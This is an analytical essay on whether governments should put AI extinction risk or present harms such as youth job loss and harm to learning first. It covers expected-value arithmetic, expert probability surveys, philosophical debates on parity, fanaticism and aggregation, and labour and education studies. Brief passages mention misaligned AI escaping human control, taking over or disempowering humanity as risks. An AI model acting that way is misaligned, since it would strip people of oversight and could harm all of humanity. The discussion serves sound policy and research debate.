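One fault of the framework is that its factors are not independent. A problem may be neglected because earlier efforts failed, in which case the neglect is a sign of low tractability. Tractability also tends to fall as more people work on a problem, so an estimate made when a field was small may be wrong once the field has grown.

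The result also depends on how narrowly one defines a problem. Thousands of people work on unemployment, but perhaps nobody works on helping court translators in one city who lose clients to AI. If neglectedness alone determined priority, those translators would come before almost everyone else, even if helping them did no more good than helping any other worker.

The forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglectedness is a weaker guide when other funders have similar values, because they tend to put more money where it does more good. In its example, a sensible government spends 8 units on cause A and 2 on cause B. B has only a quarter of A's resources, but the next unit would do no more good there than in A.

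The estimates are also crude, since most are informed guesses. If each of three guesses could be ten times too high, their product could be a thousand times too high. Surveys of specialists help mainly with importance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, asked 272 experts to estimate the probability of harms from 24 AI risks over the next five years. A government would still need to know what an extra official could do about each risk, and if it could estimate that directly, it would not need the three factors.

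The framework is useful mainly for checking arguments that base spending decisions on the size of a harm alone. It cannot settle whether the next pound should go to work on extinction or on job loss when people's estimates of tractability differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Who is setting the priorities

Cotton-Barratt recommends marginal priority for individuals and small groups, and total shares for decisions about what society as a whole should do. His term for the second is "absolute priority", which corresponds to proportional priority in the table above.

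A person choosing a career should also consider what she is good at compared with other people. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of Hermione in Harry Potter, who is better than her two friends at research, potions and wand work but cannot do everything. She should do the research, because nobody else is good at it, while Harry is not so bad at potions. Similarly, a labour economist who believes extinction is the worst harm may do more good by working on job loss than by becoming a mediocre computer scientist.

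Individuals can go wrong if they all reason alone. Suppose ten people face the worked example at the same moment, each with one unit of effort and no idea what the others will do. The first unit is worth 62 on A and 21 on B, so they all choose A and achieve 216 together. They could have achieved 231 if two of them had chosen B, and each person would still have specialised completely.

An institute can specialise for the same reason. The British AI Security Institute's decision to concentrate on security does not imply that bias is unimportant, but people harmed by bias lose out if no other body works on it. A society cannot specialise as its members do, because the government that divides the work has to check that somebody is responsible for every important harm.

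A legislature can also divide its work among committees. An education committee can examine chatbots in schools while a technology committee examines dangerous models, and neither has to decide which harm is worse. Their bills compete only when both need the same scarce resource.

Floor time, in which the whole chamber debates and votes, is one such resource. So is political capital, the goodwill that a leader uses up persuading reluctant members to support a bill. Experts are also scarce, and training more of them takes years. Someone who understands how AI models fail could advise on software that marks exams or on systems that might escape human control. Money can also be a shared resource, but a legislature can raise more of it, while the length of the session is fixed. A complaint that one harm is crowding out another is more convincing if it identifies a resource that work on both harms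 needed.

### Whether the harms can be put on one scale

The worked example measures both benefits in the same unit, but no obvious unit covers losses as different as a career, a child's ability to write and the survival of humanity. Philosophers call values incommensurable if they have no common unit of measurement.

People can often rank values even when no common unit measures them. Ruth Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices*, for example, that a lifetime achievement contributes more to someone's well-being than apple pie does. Likewise, people can judge human extinction to be worse than one student cheating in an exam without measuring both in a common unit.

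The difficult comparisons are between programmes that reduce harms, not between the harms themselves. Suppose a minister can fund either work that slightly lowers the chance of extinction or retraining for 10,000 people, and after careful thought she considers neither better. Chang would test whether they are equally good by improving one of them a little, for example by adding 100 retraining places. If the original programmes were equally good, the larger retraining programme would be better than the extinction work. If the minister still does not think it is, the original programmes were not equally good.

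Some philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argued that they can instead be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and their creativity is too different to be equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. If we imagine a series of sculptors leading up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last, it would be strange if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible.

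The same reasoning applies to the minister's choice. Retraining one person is clearly worth less than the work on extinction, so the two are comparable, and they should stay comparable as the retraining programme grows. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers question the argument from small steps, and others think "better" is vague in such cases, so there may be no definite answer.

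These theories lead to different advice. Joseph Raz thinks that reason cannot guide a choice between such options, whereas Chang thinks that a justified choice may still be possible (Boot 2008, *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*). Chang later proposed that a person can commit to one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it.

Commitment matters because repeated switching can make things worse. A minister might replace the extinction programme with retraining, then replace retraining with a slightly smaller extinction programme, and so on. She could defend each change because neither programme is better than the other, but after several years she would have a much smaller programme than she started with.

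Parity applies only when two programmes are close enough in value that neither is better, so it does not make extinction and other harms equal priorities in general. A programme that would greatly reduce the chance of extinction is clearly better than one that would retrain a dozen people.

### Letting a fair procedure decide

A person choosing between two careers on a par commits only her own working life, but a minister commits other people's money and safety, so those people have a claim to influence the decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives another reason to involve them: the people most vulnerable to AI risks are not always those best placed to reduce them. For example, a company could decide how much danger to accept while other people bore most of the loss.

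Health services face a similar problem when they decide which treatments to pay for. Norman Daniels and James Sabin's approach, "accountability for reasonableness", assumes that people cannot agree on the outcome but can agree on a fair process. The Center for Global Development lists its four conditions. The reasons for a decision must be relevant to dividing scarce resources, they must be public, people must be able to challenge the decision, and there must be some means of enforcement.

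A government could use the same approach for AI by publishing its reasons for dividing a budget between dangerous models, displaced workers and schools, and letting unions, teachers and safety researchers challenge those reasons. A minister who said extinction came first would have to explain whether it should get the whole budget or just the next million, and why she expected the money to help.

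The choice of participants would affect the result, since a panel of teachers and a panel of safety researchers could follow the same rules and produce opposite rankings. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) cites research showing that different groups identify and rate AI risks very differently, and notes that technology companies carry out most risk assessments themselves. It proposes involving the public, for example by asking people to consider scenarios.

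Political participation may also help people form a ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pildes and Elizabeth Anderson argue that individuals may not have ordered preferences until they take part in democratic institutions. This fits the AP-NORC poll, in which most Americans wanted the government to act on both control of AI and jobs. A legislature with time for only one bill could not tell from those answers which issue to address.

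Critics of Daniels and Sabin object that reasonable people also disagree about procedure, including how appeals should work. A fair process can give the losing side a reason to accept a decision, but the decision can still be bad. Such a process is especially weak when the harm is extinction, because people not yet born cannot take part and nobody could appeal once it had happened.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* recommends reviewing priorities regularly as capabilities and evidence change. A government that has given schools too little money can restore it at the next year's review, although some pupils will already have missed a year of practice. But if it has spent too little on preventing extinction, humanity may die out before the next review. Those setting priorities would therefore have to decide early how much weight to give irreversible harm, which is one of the things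 the two sides disagree about.

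## The argument for putting extinction first

People who prioritise preventing extinction argue that it would be far worse than anything else AI could do, that its probability is not negligible and that effort can lower that probability. They add that nobody could undo extinction or learn from it afterwards. Giving it priority need not mean neglecting other harms, because additional effort on one problem achieves less as more is done.

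It is easy to count the irreversibility of extinction twice in this argument. A total of all the years of life people would lose already reflects the fact that death is permanent. But irreversibility is a separate reason to act early, because a government that waits for proof that AI can kill everyone may not get it in time to prevent extinction.

The argument has two versions, because how bad extinction would be depends on whether we count everyone who might live in the future or only people alive now.

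### Counting future generations

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity survived. Earth might stay habitable for another billion years. If it could support a billion people throughout that time, at least 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives of normal length could follow. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation:

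10¹⁶ lives × 0.00000001 = 100 million lives

Bostrom estimated far larger numbers of future lives for a civilisation that spread into space or ran minds on computers. He concluded that anyone trying to benefit humanity as a whole should put reducing existential risk first.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, reached a similar conclusion in *The Precipice* (2020), where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI over the next century at about one in ten. As well as pointing to the number of future people, he argued that people alive today owe it to earlier generations not to destroy what those generations passed on.

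This version sharply distinguishes extinction from a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99%, because survivors could rebuild. But the distinction also makes the argument harder to prove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process capable of devastating the world's institutions would need another mechanism to kill the survivors.

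### Counting only people alive now

The argument can do without future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks for the sake of people alive today. Some illustrative numbers show why. Suppose a programme cuts the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, and that each person would otherwise live another 40 years:

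8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 expected lives

820,000 × 40 = about 33 million life-years

Now suppose the same money could fully protect ten million workers whom AI would otherwise displace. Without help, each would lose a tenth of their wellbeing for five years, which this calculation treats as equal to losing half a year of life:

10 million × 0.1 × 5 = 5 million life-years

The extinction programme does more than six times as much good as the jobs programme. The two would do equal good if the extinction programme cut the risk by only 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 66,000. The table shows how this break-even cut changes with the size of the other harm.

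| Harm that the other programme would prevent | Loss in life-years | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million workers lose a tenth of their wellbeing for 5 years | 5 million | 0.0015 percentage points |
| 100 million workers lose a tenth of their wellbeing for 5 years | 50 million | 0.015 percentage points |
| 200 million students lose 2% of their wellbeing for 40 years | 160 million | 0.05 percentage points |
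| 1 billion workers lose a fifth of their wellbeing for 20 years | 4 billion | 1.2 percentage points |

If only people alive today count, extinction does not automatically take priority over the most feared kind of job loss. Sparing a billion workers 20 years of hardship would be worth as much as cutting the chance of extinction by 1.2 percentage points, which is a very large cut. A retraining scheme is unlikely to do that, but one that prevented a tenth of the harm would still be worth as much as a cut of 0.12 percentage points.

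Economists can estimate how many people lose their jobs and how unemployment affects them, though forecasts for AI are uncertain. Nobody knows how much a given sum of money would lower the chance of extinction, and the comparison between the two harms depends on that more than on anything else.

The probability of extinction limits how much risk a programme can remove, although the calculation does not use it. If the risk is 10%, a programme must remove about one part in 6,600 of it to break even with the first jobs programme. If the risk is 0.1%, the programme must remove one part in 66. If the risk is below 0.0015%, even removing all of it would not be enough.

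### Estimates of the probability

Some of the most widely quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and about one in ten replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group released the results in September 2026 and says the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

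In the 2023 round, the researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Someone could therefore answer 10% because they thought humans might lose power but survive. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors reported that 38% to 51% of respondents in that round gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was put.

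The 2024 answers varied widely around the median. A quarter of respondents gave a figure of 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes that outsiders have no expert consensus to trust. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, found similar disagreement when it questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, some respondents thought it was low, and others thought nobody knew enough to give a figure.

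The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for estimates under different assumptions about AI's progress. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Such a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction. In an earlier tournament by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was near 3% among specialists and below 0.4% among superforecasters, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

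The figures that company staff gave in September 2026 were personal judgements, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions. Hubinger's figure covers the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly assumed that nobody would regulate AI or coordinate a slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his estimate "ridiculously high", according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*.

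| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
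| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, rapid progress | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Hubinger | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Nanda | Extinction, no date | At least 10% | The Standard |
| Irving | Extinction, no date | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
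| Williams | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

Each of the four 10% figures in this table refers to something different. Hubinger's claim is the boldest, since it concerns the death of everyone within ten years.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50% before the event, ten times the median among researchers in 2023. Irving and Nanda gave their figures in videos made by Palisade Research, a safety non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented among them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company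 pays her.

Who chooses to respond can also affect the results of the AI Impacts surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought the questions took existential risk for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics do the same, the surveys will overstate experts' estimates of the risk. On the other hand, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

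### Asking for a worry instead of a probability

In one survey, few AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, in June and July 2024. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, which came first, and 7.1% for jobs, which came fourth.

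The 3.4% figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Some people in these categories may have had an AI takeover in mind, but including all of them would bring the total to at most 12%.

The wording of the questions matters more. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about criminals using AI, because that is already happening. If she is asked for only one worry, she will name the criminals, and her view of extinction won't be recorded. She has to give a number when the question is about the probability of extinction, as does a colleague who would never have raised the subject, so the two surveys are compatible.

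AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns similarly when asked about several scenarios over the next 30 years. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Yet 51% gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys. But a list of main worries is also a poor guide to priorities. Only 2.3% of researchers named the loss of skills and critical thinking, the category closest to Mollick's complaint about education, but few people would conclude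 that schools can ignore the problem.

Experts also give high probabilities to catastrophes other than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they judged inequality and unemployment more than 10% likely to have catastrophic effects within five years, even if governments and companies took practical steps against them. However, $100 billion in losses, about $12 for each person alive, was enough to count as a catastrophe. A 10% chance of losing that much is a far smaller expected loss than a 10% chance of extinction.

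### Whether effort can lower the risk

Even a high probability of extinction is a reason to spend money only if the spending reduces it. The people closest to the work think it helps. Nanda says he would leave his job if he did not believe it directly reduced the danger, and 72% of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey wanted more research on AI safety. The researchers agreed much less about the pace of development. About a third said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than it does now, and another third if it developed more slowly.

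The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides the closest thing to an estimate of how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Its median expert thinks a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 is 8 percentage points more likely if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. If governments could slow AI down and reduce the risk by even a hundredth of that difference, the programme would be worth having on the figures above, since a tenth of humanity is 820 million people. But the experts were comparing two possible worlds, not predicting the effect of a policy. Progress might be slow because AI turns out to be harder to build than people think, and a law that slowed it down might affect the risk quite differently.

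Optimists expect people to deal with the danger of extinction without putting it first. They argue that governments and companies have usually fixed such problems as they arose, and that an AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world (L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks an attempt to build a deadly virus would probably fail, because each step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). If they are right, extra effort to prevent extinction would remove less risk.

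However, a low forecast of extinction risk can be a poor reason to do nothing. A reader who commented on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. If a government decided not to act because of their forecast, that assumption would be less likely to hold.

### Unfounded and tiny probabilities

People in the AI industry call the probability that AI causes extinction "p(doom)", a phrase that makes a guess look like a measurement. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

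Nobody has measured the risk of extinction, although, as Price argues, doing nothing is a choice too. Poor evidence is a bigger problem for the claim that a particular programme works. Safety research might prevent a disaster, or it might make a dangerous system reliable enough to sell. If a minister has no reason to think either effect is more likely or larger, the two effects cancel out and the programme has no expected benefit, however terrible extinction would be.

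Tiny probabilities raise a different problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. A fanatical decision rule ranks even a minute chance of a benefit above a certain smaller benefit, provided the possible benefit is large enough. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, so the rule ranks it above saving 9,000 people for certain. Bostrom described the absurdity in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger gets Pascal's wallet by promising a fantastically large reward.

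One solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold. But a thousand projects might each have too small a chance of success to pass the threshold and together make extinction much less likely. Somebody who judged each project separately would reject them all.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose someone is certain to receive a benefit and can exchange it for a slightly less likely but vastly larger one. The exchange looks sensible, and so does the next on similar terms. After enough exchanges, she is almost certain to get nothing. To avoid this, she must at some point refuse a vastly larger benefit because it is slightly less likely, or deny that a series of improvements leaves her better off. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives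 are bad enough that we should accept fanaticism.

The version that counts only living people relies on less extreme odds. Its break-even point is a 1 in 66,000 cut in the risk of extinction. That is much larger than the chance of dying on an ordinary car journey, which people still wear seat belts to reduce. A single researcher or donor would have a far smaller effect than a government programme, but would also give up far less.

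### How high risk can lower the value of survival

David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) identifies a tension in the views of people who think extinction is likely and that preventing it has astronomical value. The more dangerous the future is, the less future there is to save. In simplified form, suppose that each century of human life has the value v and that humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century. If it survives this century, it can expect a total value of v ÷ r. Cutting this century's risk by an amount d is therefore worth:

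d × v ÷ r

If the risk is 20% a century, cutting it by one percentage point this century is worth 0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.05 centuries, or five years of human life on Earth. If the risk is 2% a century, the same cut is worth 50 years. Someone who thinks the risk is higher should therefore value the same cut less. Five years for the whole of humanity is a great deal, but it is far less than the value Bostrom calculated.

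Bostrom's conclusion can still hold if the danger is temporary, an idea Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century, the one-point cut is worth 1,000 years. Thorstad finds the arguments for the hypothesis weak. People who fear AI can reply that a superintelligence that did what humans wanted could protect them from later dangers. That is possible, but the argument then depends on another prediction about a technology nobody has built.

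Thorstad's point barely changes the calculation for people alive now unless the danger is extreme. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every year, saving everyone this year would give each person about five more years of life on average instead of 40, which would remove most of the extinction programme's advantage over the jobs programme.

### People who may never exist

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that it is a loss if future people never live. Jan Narveson, in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973), argued that we should make people happy but be neutral about creating more happy people. On this view, somebody who is never born has no complaint. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), arguing that causing extinction is wrong because of what it does to people who exist, such as killing them or leaving them without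 hope, and not because later generations would never exist.

Parfit raised the best-known difficulty for views that ignore possible people. A policy that uses up natural resources changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without it. The policy therefore leaves none of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong if their lives are much poorer than those of the people who would have existed instead. Such views also imply, as some philosophers accept, that if everyone decided to have no children and humanity came to a peaceful end, it would be no loss apart from the effect on those alive.

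How much priority extinction gets depends on which of these views is accepted. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future people is about 1.2 million times the number alive today. If those people count, preventing the table's worst case of job loss, in which a billion workers lose their jobs, is worth less than cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. Extinction would then have almost absolute priority, provided the future is as long as Bostrom supposes. If they do not count, 8.2 billion living people could still lose their lives, but large present harms can compete with extinction for priority.

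### Whether small losses can outweigh deaths

All these calculations rely on aggregation, the adding up of losses to different people. T. M. Scanlon argued against it with a famous example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones, crushing his hand and giving him very painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. His injuries will not get worse if they wait until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they must rescue him at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

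Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) defends a middle position in which losses add up only if each is serious enough compared with the worst loss on the other side. His test is whether a person could justifiably spare herself the smaller harm instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. She may save her own leg rather than a stranger's life, but she may not let him die to avoid a headache, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can.

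At first sight, limited aggregation supports putting extinction first. Losing a tenth of one's wellbeing for five years is far less serious than death. If such a loss is too small to count against death, ten million of them cannot outweigh one life. But years of poverty after permanent unemployment might be serious enough to count.

However, extinction work in the worked example lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, rather than rescuing anyone from certain death. For someone with 40 years left to live, that is worth 0.004 years, or about a day and a half. Each displaced worker would lose the equivalent of half a year, which is 125 times as much. If the strength of people's claims depends on their prospects beforehand, only the workers have serious claims, and those of the rest of humanity are trivial.

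That result changes again if nobody knows which workers will lose their jobs. If the ten million could be any of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, each has about a 1 in 350 chance of being among them, and the expected loss falls to about half a day. The extinction programme then offers each person more than the jobs programme does. It seems odd that a government's priorities should depend on whether it can identify the affected workers in advance.

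Some philosophers look instead at what eventually happens to people. This works well for ordinary dangers such as road accidents. If each of 8.2 billion people separately faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, about 820,000 will almost certainly die, and each will have lost a whole life. With extinction, either everybody dies or nobody does, and there is a 99.99% chance that the programme makes no difference to anyone. Discounting people's claims to reflect that chance makes them weak again. But without the discount, the slightest chance of a death would outweigh any number of smaller losses, so nobody could justify the risk of driving to a chemist for headache tablets.

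In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Emma Curran argues that work to prevent catastrophe typically gives future people only very weak claims to help, whether judged by their prospects or by outcomes. So someone who doubts that small claims add up cannot justify prioritising this work simply by pointing to the enormous number of people who might live.

Defenders of aggregation reply that societies must add up small risks to set speed limits or approve vaccines. They can add that extinction would kill everyone, including the displaced workers. But a worker who thought only of her own interests would still choose the jobs programme, because it would gain her half a year and the extinction programme only a day and a half. The extinction programme would have to cut the risk by 1.25 percentage points to offer her as much, about 820 times the cut at which it breaks even when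 everyone's gains are added together.

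## The argument for putting present harms first

In their May 2023 essay, Lazar and colleagues gave most of the reasons for putting present harms first. They wrote that AI systems were already causing "much more concentrated harm", which people could reduce straight away. They thought the greatest danger came from people who use technology to gather wealth and power, and that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement were best placed to do this. They also asked why anyone should expect society to cope with future AI if it would not do the hard work of coping with today's. Narayanan has since given up the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from other harms, but someone can reject that claim and still think present harms should come first.

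The argument rests on four reasons: people can observe present harms, delay lets those harms become entrenched, tested remedies exist, and someone is answerable to the people harmed. A reason that holds for one harm may not hold for another. Lazar and his co-authors discussed inequality and the loss of freedom, but not unemployment or schools.

### Certainty about jobs

Payroll records can show job losses, but showing that AI caused them is much harder. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

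Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%, so the study found no widespread job loss.

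Some details suggest that AI is the cause. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help them do the work. But the gap shrinks when the researchers allow for other differences between occupations. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 in firms with records going back to 2018.

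| Differences between occupations taken into account | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Exposure to rising interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last estimate is not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of 3. The degree adjustment is hard to interpret. AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment could remove part of AI's own effect, or it could reveal that graduate jobs are declining for another reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive, not proof that AI caused the decline.

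The main rival explanation is remote work. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and train, so managers may prefer to hire experienced people. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this explanation with 243 million records of new hires from CVs and 407 million online job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They compared how hiring changed between 2017 and 2025 in occupations more and less exposed to AI and to remote work.

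Taken separately, remote work and AI each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires who were junior. When the researchers included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. By 2025, remote work had shifted about one in 20 financial analyst hires from junior to senior, relative to hires of construction carpenters. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also went on to hire relatively fewer juniors.

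The two explanations are difficult to separate because remote work and AI affect much the same occupations. When occupations are ranked by their exposure to each, the correlation between the rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. The studies also measured different outcomes over different periods. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors counted young people in work up to June 2026. Adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work narrowed the gap only slightly. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of hiring and stopped in 2025, so they could not have seen AI's effect grow in 2026.

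Other economists lean towards remote work as the explanation. David Deming of Harvard told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Moneywise's *NY Fed research finds you're more likely to get a remote job* reports a rough estimate by three economists that attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank as finding that the evidence does not yet support attributing the pattern to either cause.

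Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment instead of a fall in hiring. They used the American government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, compared with 6.3% in the summer of 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was almost two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

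This result is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who cannot find programming work and takes a shop job is not unemployed, but there is one fewer young programmer on the payroll. In ADP's data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2% lower. Fairlie and Wu also excluded graduates who went on to further study, so their figures would not include anyone who did so because they could not find a job. They warn that the classes of 2027 and later could be worse affected if firms continue to use AI more.

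The evidence is clearer for some small groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online marketplace for freelancers, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. It is therefore reasonably certain that some workers have lost income to AI and that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind their peers, but it is not certain that AI explains most of the gap between those young people and their peers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young Americans without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

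This evidence shows only modest job losses, so it does not support the argument that mass unemployment should take priority over extinction because it is "already happening".

### Certainty about learning

Researchers can establish more about education because they can randomly assign pupils to use a chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics pupils in Turkey. One group practised with "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used "GPT Tutor", which teachers had helped design and which gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only their usual materials, such as textbooks, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

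In an early abstract, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that pupils practising with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the third group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When the researchers took the chatbots away, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. They had used it as a "crutch", and their practice scores had hidden how little they were learning. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss, but this does not show that they learned more, despite their much higher practice scores.

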